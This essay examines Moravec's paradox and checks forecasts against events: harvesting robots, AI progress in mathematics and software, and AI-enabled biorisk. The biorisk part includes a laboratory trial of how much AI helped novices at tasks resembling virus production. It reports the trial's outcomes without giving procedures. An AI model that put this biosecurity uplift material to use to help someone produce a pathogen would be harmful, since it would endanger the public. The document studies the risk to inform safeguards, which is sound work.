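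People may also expect a machine's ability to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many another person or an AI had got right. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions a set and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic. Feedback brought the estimates closer together, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than the more accurate human ones, although the researchers had chosen AI systems and people with similar scores.

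In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied what people infer from a single AI answer. They collected 18,972 cases in which a person guessed whether an AI would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise the guess. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their first guess. The researchers trained a program to imitate human expectations, using nearly all the cases, including those with unchanged guesses. They then compared the expectations it produced with the answers of eight language models.

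GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched those expectations best when the imagined user was willing to rely on an answer with a 50% chance of being right. It matched them worst for a user who demanded 99% confidence, because its answers had led people to trust it too much. Scores at that level differed only slightly, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best of the smaller models. The finding suggests that better models do not automatically become easier to predict, but it doesn't show that they become much harder.

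These experiments used older models, and ChatGPT's flat line on school mathematics may not be typical. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people with three recent AI systems on five kinds of puzzle, including mazes, sudoku and minesweeper. Within each kind, the puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the AI. The average correlation was 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlations between the AI systems were similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. Some individual correlations were weak, such as the one between people and GPT on sudoku, which was 0.17 and could plausibly have been zero. Still, human difficulty seems to be a fair guide to which of two mazes an AI will find harder, though it may be a poor guide to whether an AI will find mazes harder than fruit picking.

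### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that the paradox is neither true nor useful.

Narayanan's main complaint is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would score a sample of tasks for how hard each is for people and for machines, then plot the results. Narayanan argues that AI researchers have in effect looked only at the half of the plot where tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and nobody talks about them because programmers solve them every day. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, and serious researchers mostly avoid them.

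That leaves tasks that are easy only for people, such as playing soccer, and tasks that are easy only for machines, such as searching the web. Researchers care about the first group because those tasks are good tests of progress, and about the second because they are useful. Anyone who looks only at these two groups will find that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers consider worth working on and cannot predict what will be easy or hard for AI.

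He also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Even if reasoning is new, it builds on much older abilities, as Moravec himself said, and may be impossible to learn without them. Moravec praised STRIPS, a program from the 1970s that planned how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs worked in closed settings with fixed rules, like chess, and failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense.

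Narayanan suggests that AI's reasoning depends on whether it can get fast and accurate feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from every result, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. He adds that people used computer vision to illustrate Moravec's paradox until deep learning solved much of vision around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

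Narayanan thinks the paradox does harm because it encourages people to expect superhuman reasoning soon and reassures them that robots are a long way off, although he thinks a breakthrough in robotics could come at any time.

The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes a milder version of the same argument. People remember the surprising cases, and how hard a task is for humans probably has little to do with how hard it is for machines. The post gives protein folding as one example of a task that is hard for both, though a commenter pointed out that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold mostly fails only on proteins that experts also fail on.

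The best reply to Narayanan is that he refutes a claim Moravec did not make. Moravec compared formal reasoning as a group with perception and movement as a group. He didn't say that difficulty is reversed for every task, so it doesn't matter that tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology made this point, and another gave a reason to expect the difference. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, since each of the 64 squares needs only half a byte, while no practical amount of data could fully describe a flower. A one-megapixel colour photograph takes about 3 million bytes, roughly 100,000 times as many as the chess position. A robot using such a photograph to pick an apple has to work out which bytes are relevant, and most are not.

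A comment on the forum post reconciles this with the puzzle results by suggesting that tasks fall on many separate scales, such as one for recognising objects and another for manipulating symbols. On any one scale, what is harder for people may also be harder for machines. But the range of human ability covers only a small part of each scale, and machines may be far above it on one scale and far below it on another. That would explain both the correlations of 0.59 to 0.72 within a family of puzzles and the enormous gap between machines' performance at proving theorems and at picking apples.

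The reply defends Moravec's original comparison but not the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It also only partly answers the charge that the paradox predicts nothing, since a rule about two broad groups of tasks cannot rank the tasks within either group. Erdil did make predictions with his version. In December 2024 he predicted that the abstract parts of mathematics and science, along with software engineering, would be among the first kinds of work that AI would automate, and that the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would be among the later ones. So far he has been right about mathematics, but this is modest evidence because AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote.

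### After the proofs of autumn 2026

Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved." He also based much of his work on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, though he allowed that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough might come the next day. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, so superhuman AI reasoning now exists in mathematics, at least.

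His account of why AI improves in some fields and not in others has held up better. Software can check a formal proof line by line, so mathematics offers the fast, accurate feedback that he thought chess had and law lacked. But mathematics is more open-ended than chess, because a mathematician may have to invent the idea that makes a proof possible rather than choose among a few dozen legal moves. The 2026 results therefore show that an open-ended search can succeed when the test of success is strict. They mostly do not bear on his doubts about law, which has no such test.

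The proofs also support Moravec's remark that abstract thought is not intrinsically difficult, though not in the way he had in mind. They came from neural networks, not from programs like STRIPS. These networks were trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they started from much that people had already worked out. The proofs appeared 38 years after his book and well over a decade after computers became good at recognising objects. If reasoning includes research mathematics, one important part of perception turned out to be easier than reasoning.

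### Which explanation fits the harvest

Moravec and Erdil both give reasons to expect picking to lag behind mathematics, and it has. But the age of a skill cannot explain the differences within harvesting. People pick fresh and processing tomatoes with the same hands and eyes, yet machines took over the processing harvest in about five years and have not taken over the fresh one. Warehouse robots pick up varied goods far more reliably than the Michigan group's robot picks apples, although grasping a box is not a newer skill than grasping an apple. The jobs in each pair differ in how much disorder the machine has to deal with, and the two tomato harvests also differ in how much damage buyers accept.

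Narayanan's distinction between closed and open settings explains these cases better, although he drew it to explain reasoning. A conveyor belt, a field of tomatoes that ripen together and a fruiting wall all make an open setting more closed. Jang calls redesigning the surroundings pragmatic and fine for commercial purposes. He also says it feels like conceding that robots cannot do things the way people do, but growers have no reason to share that concern.

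Feedback matters in harvesting too. Anyone can tell at once whether an apple came off the tree, though bruises take longer to show. But a robot can't easily practice many times because the harvest is short, whereas a computer can check attempted proofs day and night.

Narayanan's point about what researchers choose to work on also has some support. Researchers published more on detecting the crop than on gripping it, so neglect may explain some of the apparent difficulty of robot hands. It can't explain all of it, since the well-funded engineers of the 1960s and 1970s still failed with fresh peaches.

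Minsky's explanation of why people expected picking to be easy fits the engineers' own accounts. Birrell, for example, did not at first plan for his lettuce robot to correct its movement as it went, which people do constantly without noticing. The SWEEPER team expected longer stalks to make peppers easier to cut, but the longer stalks did not help. These specialists had worked on the task for years, so ignorance of robots cannot explain their mistaken expectations. For people who only watched a demonstration or read about one, the habit that Brooks describes, and that Dreyfuss and Raux measured, is probably the more important cause.

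## Forecasts of harvesting robots and of AI, checked against events

Growers' organisations, robot makers and researchers have often predicted when picking robots would arrive, and several of their dates have passed. Most of the robots came years late or have not come at all. AI researchers made the opposite mistake about mathematics, which machines mastered decades earlier than predicted.

### An orange picker by 2010

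In the summer of 2007, *With labor at a premium, robotic fruit picker shows promise*, an article in The Produce News, said it seemed "only a matter of time" before a robot was picking Californian oranges and Washington apples. The article is undated, but it describes a mid-June test, and its figures roughly match those in *Robotic Fruit Pickers Could Pick Off Migrant Workers* (Phelps, 2007), a radio report from 1 August that year.

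The Citrus Research Board, a Californian growers' body, was paying for the work, which was done by Vision Robotics, a San Diego company that had started out with robotic vacuum cleaners. The company planned two machines. A scout would photograph the trees and map every orange in three dimensions, and a harvester with many arms would then calculate the best picking order and follow it. In the June test, a robot arm photographed a potted orange tree and a computer turned the pictures into a picking pattern. Ted Batkin, the board's president, expected the scout to be ready for commercial production in 18 to 24 months and the harvester within another 12, in time for the 2010 or 2011 crop.

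Batkin said the project had about 20 steps, and seven or eight were done. Most of the rest "should progress very rapidly as they are mostly mechanical engineering steps," he said. Derek Morikawa, who ran Vision Robotics, also thought the hardest part was knowing where the fruit is. He said in Fruit Growers News' *Industry invests dollars to allay labor fears* (2008) that after that, finding the most efficient way to pick it was "just math."

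But a robot can locate a fruit and still be unable to reach it. Williams and colleagues' kiwifruit robot could reach only 231 of 414 fruit. The steps Batkin expected to go quickly included getting a gripper past the branches and detaching the fruit unbruised, but later robots lost much of their crop at those two steps.

The harvester never reached the groves. Fruit Growers News (2011) reported that in December 2011 growers of fresh apples, sweet cherries and peaches were still waiting for a machine that could pick fruit without bruising it. Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that by 2013 Vision Robotics was working on a lettuce thinner and a grapevine pruner.

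A shortage of money may be part of the reason. Batkin's dates assumed about $5 million in private donations, but by mid-2008 the growers' bodies in California and Washington had put in about $1.7 million. The board spent a year on a cost analysis before it paid for any software, and Good Fruit Grower's *Robots look cost effective* (2008) gives its figure for hand picking as $18 a bin. But nobody had built the harvester, so its cost was a guess. The analysis assumed that a scout and a harvester would cost about $350,000. Batkin put the price nearer $400,000 that summer, and by September Morikawa expected about $500,000, according to *Robots may become essential on US farms* (Adelman, 2007). Harrell, whose 1987 estimate for orange picking held up, was building the robot himself.

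### Strawberries in two years

In a March 2018 NPR report carried by Michigan Public, Bob Pitzer of Harvest CROO said that the company's strawberry robot would be doing real work in the fields in another two years. The company wanted the machine to harvest 30 acres a day and replace up to 30 pickers, according to the World Economic Forum's *There's one thing robots can't do as well as humans*. Seven years after the NPR report, according to Thompson's *Autonomous Harvesters Key to Florida Strawberry Survival*, the company announced that it had matched human crews, but its co-founder Gary Wishnatzki said it needed more investment to reach a commercial scale.

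Wishnatzki told Paluska in *Berry Picking Robots* that the new machine replaces about 25 people, and that a strawberry farm needs about one worker per acre to complete a three-day picking cycle. At that rate, a machine that does the work of 25 people would cover about eight acres a day. The company has come close to its goal for pickers replaced but has reached only about a quarter of its goal for acreage.

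Western Growers, the trade association, made the forecasts that are easiest to check, because it used percentages and later published a comparison with events. In its 2021 report on harvest automation, it expected significant advances within three to five years, according to SFTW. In February 2022, Western Growers (2022) forecast that growers would automate 20% of harvest activities by 2025, and 30% to 60% of the work before and alongside the harvest, such as weeding and thinning.

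Western Growers' *Our Next Move in Automation* (2025) reports that effectively 0% of harvest labour and 2% to 3% of other field labour was automated in 2024. The forecast counted activities rather than labour, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that difference to explain it.

The association had also set a goal in 2021, which The Packer's *Western Growers* described at the launch as automating half of the harvest within ten years. Western Growers has since described it both as automating half of all farm labour in specialty crops and as accelerating automation by 50%, which is a much weaker aim. Harvesting takes two-thirds of the hours that California's growers pay for. If growers elsewhere divide their labour in the same way, automating 2% to 3% of the other third amounts to at most 1% of the total.

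Western Growers blames an 80% fall in venture capital for farm and food technology over four years, and the difficulty of building a hand, and software to guide it, that can pick a crop gently and pack it without damage. But it now says that many start-ups need five to seven years or more, and $50 million to $100 million, to reach commercial scale. A forecast of three to five years was too short to allow for that. By September 2026 growers had watched machines harvest broccoli, romaine lettuce and celery at field demonstrations. These may count as the advances the 2021 report expected, although Western Growers warns in *Automated Harvesting* (2026) that showing a machine can do a task "is only the beginning."

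### Britain's two forecasts

In *Fruit-picking robots* (Ingenia, December 2022), Dominic Joyeux wrote that commercially viable robots could be picking and packing some of Britain's summer crops within two to four years. His main example was Dogtooth, a Cambridge company with 70 robots already picking strawberries grown on raised tables. Its chief executive, Duncan Robertson, said the next model would pick as cheaply as people and that the first deliveries would be in 2024/25.

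This forecast has held up better than the American ones. Dogtooth had begun commercial deployment by July 2026, according to *Dogtooth raises GBP £14 million for fruit-harvesting robots* (Lagonsin, 2026), and its new model picked more than seven berries a minute in farm trials, up from one or two. If a berry weighs 20 grams, that is about 8.4 kilograms an hour, compared with Ingenia's figure of 15 to 30 kilograms for a person. The robot can work 16-hour shifts, so it could pick about 134 kilograms a day, as much as a slow picker manages in nine hours. Whether it picks as cheaply as a person therefore depends on what it costs to buy and run. Picking from raised tables is also easier than picking in a field.

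Defra's *Automation in horticulture review* (2022), published five months before Joyeux's article, was more pessimistic. It concluded that selective harvesting robots were unlikely to be commercially available until "well after 2030" if the government left their development to the market. Simon Pearson of the University of Lincoln, who co-chaired the review, also told Ingenia that robots would match human costs in three or four years. He may have meant that one crop would come first and a general market much later. Still, the two forecasts would have led growers to very different plans.

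### Who was wrong, and by how much

Some people were cautious from the start. In 2007 the agricultural economist Philip Martin told Adelman it was unclear whether immigration enforcement would drive away enough workers to justify spending heavily on machines. The University of Florida engineer Schueller (2016) guessed in *Predicting technological trends in citrus field equipment* that it would be "a very long time" before robotic arms picked juice oranges one by one, but expected self-driving sprayers and mowers soon.

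| Forecaster | Group | Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin, 2007 | Growers' body | Robots picking oranges in the groves | 2010 or 2011 | None, at least 15 years late |
| Morikawa, 2007 | Builder | The same, in at least four years | 2011 at the earliest | None |
| Martin, 2007 | Economist | Unclear whether machines would pay | No date | Right so far |
| Schueller, 2016 | Academic engineer | "A very long time" for juice oranges | No date | Right so far |
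| Pitzer, 2018 | Builder | Strawberry robot in commercial work | 2020 | Company announced parity with crews in 2025, then sought money to scale up |
| Western Growers, 2021 | Growers' body | Significant advances in harvesting | 2024 to 2026 | Demonstrations, but no harvester at scale |
| Western Growers, 2022 | Growers' body | 20% of harvest activities automated | 2025 | Effectively 0% in 2024 |
| Robertson, 2022 | Builder | Deliveries of a robot as cheap as people | 2024/25 | In commercial use, cost parity not shown |
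| Defra's review, 2022 | Government and academic | No selective harvesters on the market until well after 2030 | After 2030 | Too early to score, though Dogtooth is an early exception |

The growers' bodies that were paying for robots, or campaigning for them, made the largest errors. Batkin expected citrus growers to wait three to four years, and they have now waited 19. He was also more optimistic than the company building the machine. The builders' forecasts were closer. Pitzer forecast two years and it took seven, even by his company's own account, while Robertson seems to have been late by a year or two at most.

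How optimistic a forecast was seems to depend more on whether the forecaster wanted robots to succeed than on the forecaster's occupation. Nick Marston, chairman of British Berry Growers, said that replacing pickers with robots was a long way off, according to Farmers Weekly's *Long-term Seasonal Workers Scheme vital, concludes review*. He was asking the government for more visas for seasonal workers at the time, and the prospect of robots arriving soon would have weakened his case. Among academics, Schueller had no robot to promote. Williams and colleagues did, and they expected their kiwifruit machine to reach 70% of the crop with further work, but it reached 55.8%. Harrell is the exception, an academic who was building a robot and still forecast that it would cost too much.

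The forecasts by the economists and Schueller look accurate partly because they gave no dates. Only a quick success could have proved "a very long time" wrong. The sample is also small, and it leans towards optimists because journalists are more likely to report a bold date than a noncommittal answer.

### A probability for every job

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations, including farm work. They concluded that about 47% of jobs were at risk.

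Frey and Osborne started with 70 occupations that they could judge with some confidence. With other machine-learning researchers, they read the official description of each job and labelled it 1 if computers could do all its tasks and 0 if not. They then took nine ratings of each job from a US government database, covering such things as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned which ratings went with which label. The more an occupation's ratings resembled those of the jobs labelled 1, the higher the probability of being automatable it was given. Frey and Osborne ran the program on all 702 occupations and called any probability above 70% high risk, meaning that automation might come within a decade or two.

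The group that includes crop pickers, "miscellaneous agricultural workers", got about 87%. Mathematicians got about 5%, and developers of application software about 4%.

Thirteen years later, that order looks wrong. People still pick most fresh fruit. Mathematicians and programmers still have work too, but AI can do far more of their tasks than of fruit pickers' tasks.

The forecast has not strictly failed. Its period of a decade or two from 2013 runs to 2033, and the occupational group also includes people who drive farm machinery or tend animals. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not what farmers would pay for. If 87% is right on average, about one such occupation in eight should not be automated.

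Frey and Osborne knew that handling objects was hard for machines. In *Future of Employment*, a set of slides about their work, they named perception and manipulation as a bottleneck and said that unstructured surroundings are difficult to automate. Even so, their forecast probably went wrong because its nine ratings described what a job demands of a person. Picking fruit takes no unusual dexterity by human standards, and none of the ratings recorded whether a worker's target is lying on a conveyor or hidden behind leaves.

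Their low figures for intellectual work probably have a different cause. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that they assumed computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Neural networks that learn from data made that assumption obsolete within a decade.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers misjudged mathematics badly too. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, for a paper called *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Among other things, they asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching particular milestones. The typical answers for four of them were:

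| Milestone | Expected around | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Robots still in the laboratory or near a pilot in 2026 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs such as a sorting routine | 2024 | Language models could do it by 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates | 2050 | By 2026 AI was proving much harder theorems |
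| Routinely prove new theorems good enough for top journals | 2060 | By autumn 2026 AI had proved theorems that had been open for decades |

The surveyed researchers expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before they matched the best students at mathematics, but machines did the mathematics first. The researchers were too optimistic about the manual task and far too cautious about the mental one. Each of them judged only a few of the 32 milestones, so each date rests on a small sample, but errors of more than 20 years are too large to be noise. The last milestone also required systems to choose their own theorems, so it may not be fully met.

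Researchers have since moved their predicted dates earlier. In late 2023, Grace's group surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

Erdil thinks that forecasters go wrong by assuming future AI will do what present AI does, only better. He reproduces Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could and could not do. The list omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which mattered most by 2025. For tasks that machines cannot yet do at all, Erdil would reason instead from the computation and data that a human brain needs to learn them. This gives him a 10% or higher chance of human-level AI by 2030. He treats the figure as rough, and it depends heavily on a guess about how much computation it will take to find better learning methods.

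He does accept extrapolation for tasks that machines already do passably, and by that rule harvesting should have been easy to forecast. Robots picked 75% to 80% of the fruit in the best trials of the 1980s and 1990s, and Bac and colleagues found no overall improvement across three decades of machines. Extrapolating from that record would have meant forecasting little improvement, but Batkin reasoned from one successful test on a potted tree.

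### Software forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts of AI's software ability have instead been too low, even when they followed the trend. Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress and works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. In January 2026 she predicted how far models would get by the end of the year. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her software predictions much too conservative.

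METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. When Cotra made her forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Progress might have been speeding up, so she forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

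Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, where the old trend implied six or seven. The estimate's 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours, so it could still fit the trend. Cotra gave more weight to other evidence. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person over eight hours, and the new model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written, imperfectly and from very precise specifications, a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take people weeks or months.

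Her revised guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours, over four times her January figure. She doubted that METR could devise tasks long enough to check the new guess.

### An apple as a two-second task

Within software, the time a task takes a person is a useful measure of its difficulty for a model, because longer programming tasks mostly consist of more steps of the same kind. A programmer reads code, changes it and runs it, and each decision depends on the earlier ones. A model that can complete five hours of this work can usually manage a ten-minute repair.

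The time a task takes a person does not show how hard picking is for a robot. A worker on a platform picks an apple about every 1.4 seconds, and METR's tasks run from about one second to about 20 hours, so picking one would rank among the easiest. By this measure, Opus 4.6 could do tasks some 30,000 times harder. Yet Zhu and colleagues' apple robot failed on one attempt in five, far more often than warehouse robots do, though a person can pick up either an apple or a parcel in a few seconds. Much of the difference comes from leaves and branches, which hinder robots far more than people.

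Counting a whole shift as the task is no better, because a shift is about 20,000 separate picks and each has little effect on the next. Counted as one task, eight hours of picking would be as hard as writing a simple browser game, Cotra's example of an eight-hour task. Cotra similarly says that a school test of a hundred short sums is not one long task. She also reports a colleague's idea of measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. By that measure harvesting would look easier still, because enough pickers could clear an orchard in minutes.

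METR designed its measure for software, so none of this counts against its use there. But it would be a mistake to treat a model's time horizon as a general level of ability and conclude that the model must already be able to do anything a person does in seconds.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks argues that forecasts like Batkin's set dates that are too early because people confuse processes that move at different speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can then spread within months. Going from a well-engineered product to mass use takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy takes over 50. His example is the driverless car. He first saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, two years after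 the French robot picked its apple. In 2026 Waymo was licensed to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the traffic.

Brooks has tested his own judgment in public. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and he has reviewed them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year:

- He expected no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.
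- He expected electric cars to make up less than 30% of American car sales until at least 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.
- He expected no robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He knows of no solid demonstration of even one.

By mid-2026 he had settled every prediction with a date before 2030, some of them early, and he concluded that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. However, he marks his own work, and a "no earlier than" prediction counts as right whether the event comes a year after the date, 30 years after or never. He also admits that he has relaxed some definitions, for instance by accepting taxis that remote staff can help, and that he predicted a major new development in AI but had no idea it would be language models.

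Brooks's rule about slow deployment also has exceptions. He did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would scale up its Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 total launches at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. Chatbots spread far faster than the 20 years he allowed for software, since anyone with a browser could use one. California's tomato growers went from harvesting 0.5% of their crop by machine to 95% in seven years. So the long wait for picking robots has come between the first demonstration and a machine worth buying, not from slow adoption of good machines. That stage has taken longer than the ten to twenty years Brooks allowed for research.

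In 2025 he added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Like his "no earlier than" forecasts, it can be wrong only by being too pessimistic. A robot that picked soft fruit as quickly and gently as a person would count strongly against it.

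## Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

When forecasts of fruit-picking robots are wrong, growers and investors lose money. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities, the AI abilities that could enable mass harm, matter more because governments and AI companies use them to decide when safeguards must be ready. Expecting such a capability too late leaves people unprotected, while expecting it too early may lead to restrictions on useful research for little benefit. The best evidence comes from biology, where researchers have collected numerical forecasts from experts and then measured what happened. The experts underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory.

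### A virology test that AI passed early

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments, and published the results in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. One question was when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to troubleshoot failed experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030.

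The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how well virologists and AI models did on the test. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could match the top team. The abstract of the full report, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, confirms both the forecast and the result. This happened within months of the survey, so the median forecast was at least five years too late. AI researchers had made the same kind of error about mathematics.

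The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. On that view, the experts' estimates should have risen about fivefold once o3 passed. But a later survey of 77 other forecasters, using a slightly broader definition of the event, again produced a median of 0.3%. The second group may have been more sceptical from the start, or its members may not have known about o3. People may also take a test less seriously once a machine has passed it. Some scepticism would be reasonable, since a written test leaves out the laboratory work.

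### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do that work. Their trial, run for the research non-profit Active Site, measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI's help than without it. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

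The participants worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The materials were low-risk, but the tasks together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

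The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The table combines this result with the rates for each task, which come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

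Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks, compared with four of the 77 with it. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The AI users got further, though, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

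This was less help than most experts had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed the 77 forecasters mentioned above before the results came out. They included 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, as well as 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecasts of the share who would complete the core tasks were:

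| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. With only 17 of them the ranking is uncertain, but they expected more than four times as many novices in the internet-only group to succeed as actually did. They may not have noticed how much skill their own work takes, as can happen with fruit picking.

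The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists were closer to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks, which is also an increase of about a third, but that estimate is so uncertain that the match could be luck. The virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* also doubted whether general AI models could help novices plan experiments. Their doubts about AI were reasonable, but specialists who overrate untrained people will also overrate the threat those people pose, with or without AI.

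### What the trial could have missed

"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "no difference", particularly in a trial where so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an improvement from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting one to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

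The averages may also hide the results of the people who matter most. If success at one task had been unrelated to success at another, the rates in the table imply that only 1% to 2% of each group would have completed all three. The actual figures were three to five times as high, so a few people must have succeeded at nearly everything. This is partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. But talent or persistence probably mattered too, and someone who sets out to cause harm may resemble those few more than the average volunteer. Only four people in one group and five in the other completed all three tasks, which is too few to tell whether AI helped them.

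Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real project would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish. Other features made it harder. Participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. Those in the AI group varied in how well they used the AI, and 40% never showed it a picture of their work. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think it had helped them less, while people without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them.

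Many people read the result as proof that novices lacked hand skills that no text could supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND checked this explanation by reading the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. They looked at the DNA task, which begins with a choice made entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so poor hand skills seemed to be the obstacle.

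The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded by hand, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% instead of 21%. The AI models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

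If all 60 had started from the right choice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Still, the trial partly measured a weakness that AI companies have since reduced, and a repeat with current models could well show a larger effect.

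### Advising a person and replacing one

Fruit detection improved greatly after 2012, but the share of the crop that robots picked rose much less, because a robot must also complete every later step. Similarly, AI scored highly on the virology test, which covers one part of the work, but the laboratory trial found little gain on the whole. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes an evaluation in which AI systems had to design, run and analyse experiments on a powerful microscope. Their scores on questions about the field did not reliably predict how well they did the work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, according to which trained scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

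The analogy with harvesting robots fails for an AI that advises a person. A robot must do the whole job itself, so its weakest step limits the result, but the AI has to supply only the step that the person lacks.

Suppose a task has three steps, and novices who reach them complete the first 90% of the time, the second 90% and the third 10%. They finish the whole task about 8% of the time. An AI that guarantees success on the first two steps raises this only to 10%, even though it would score very well on tests of those steps. If the AI instead raises the third step from 10% to 50%, novices finish about 40% of the time, five times as often. The AI's average score across the steps is a poor measure of how much it helps novices unless one knows where they get stuck.

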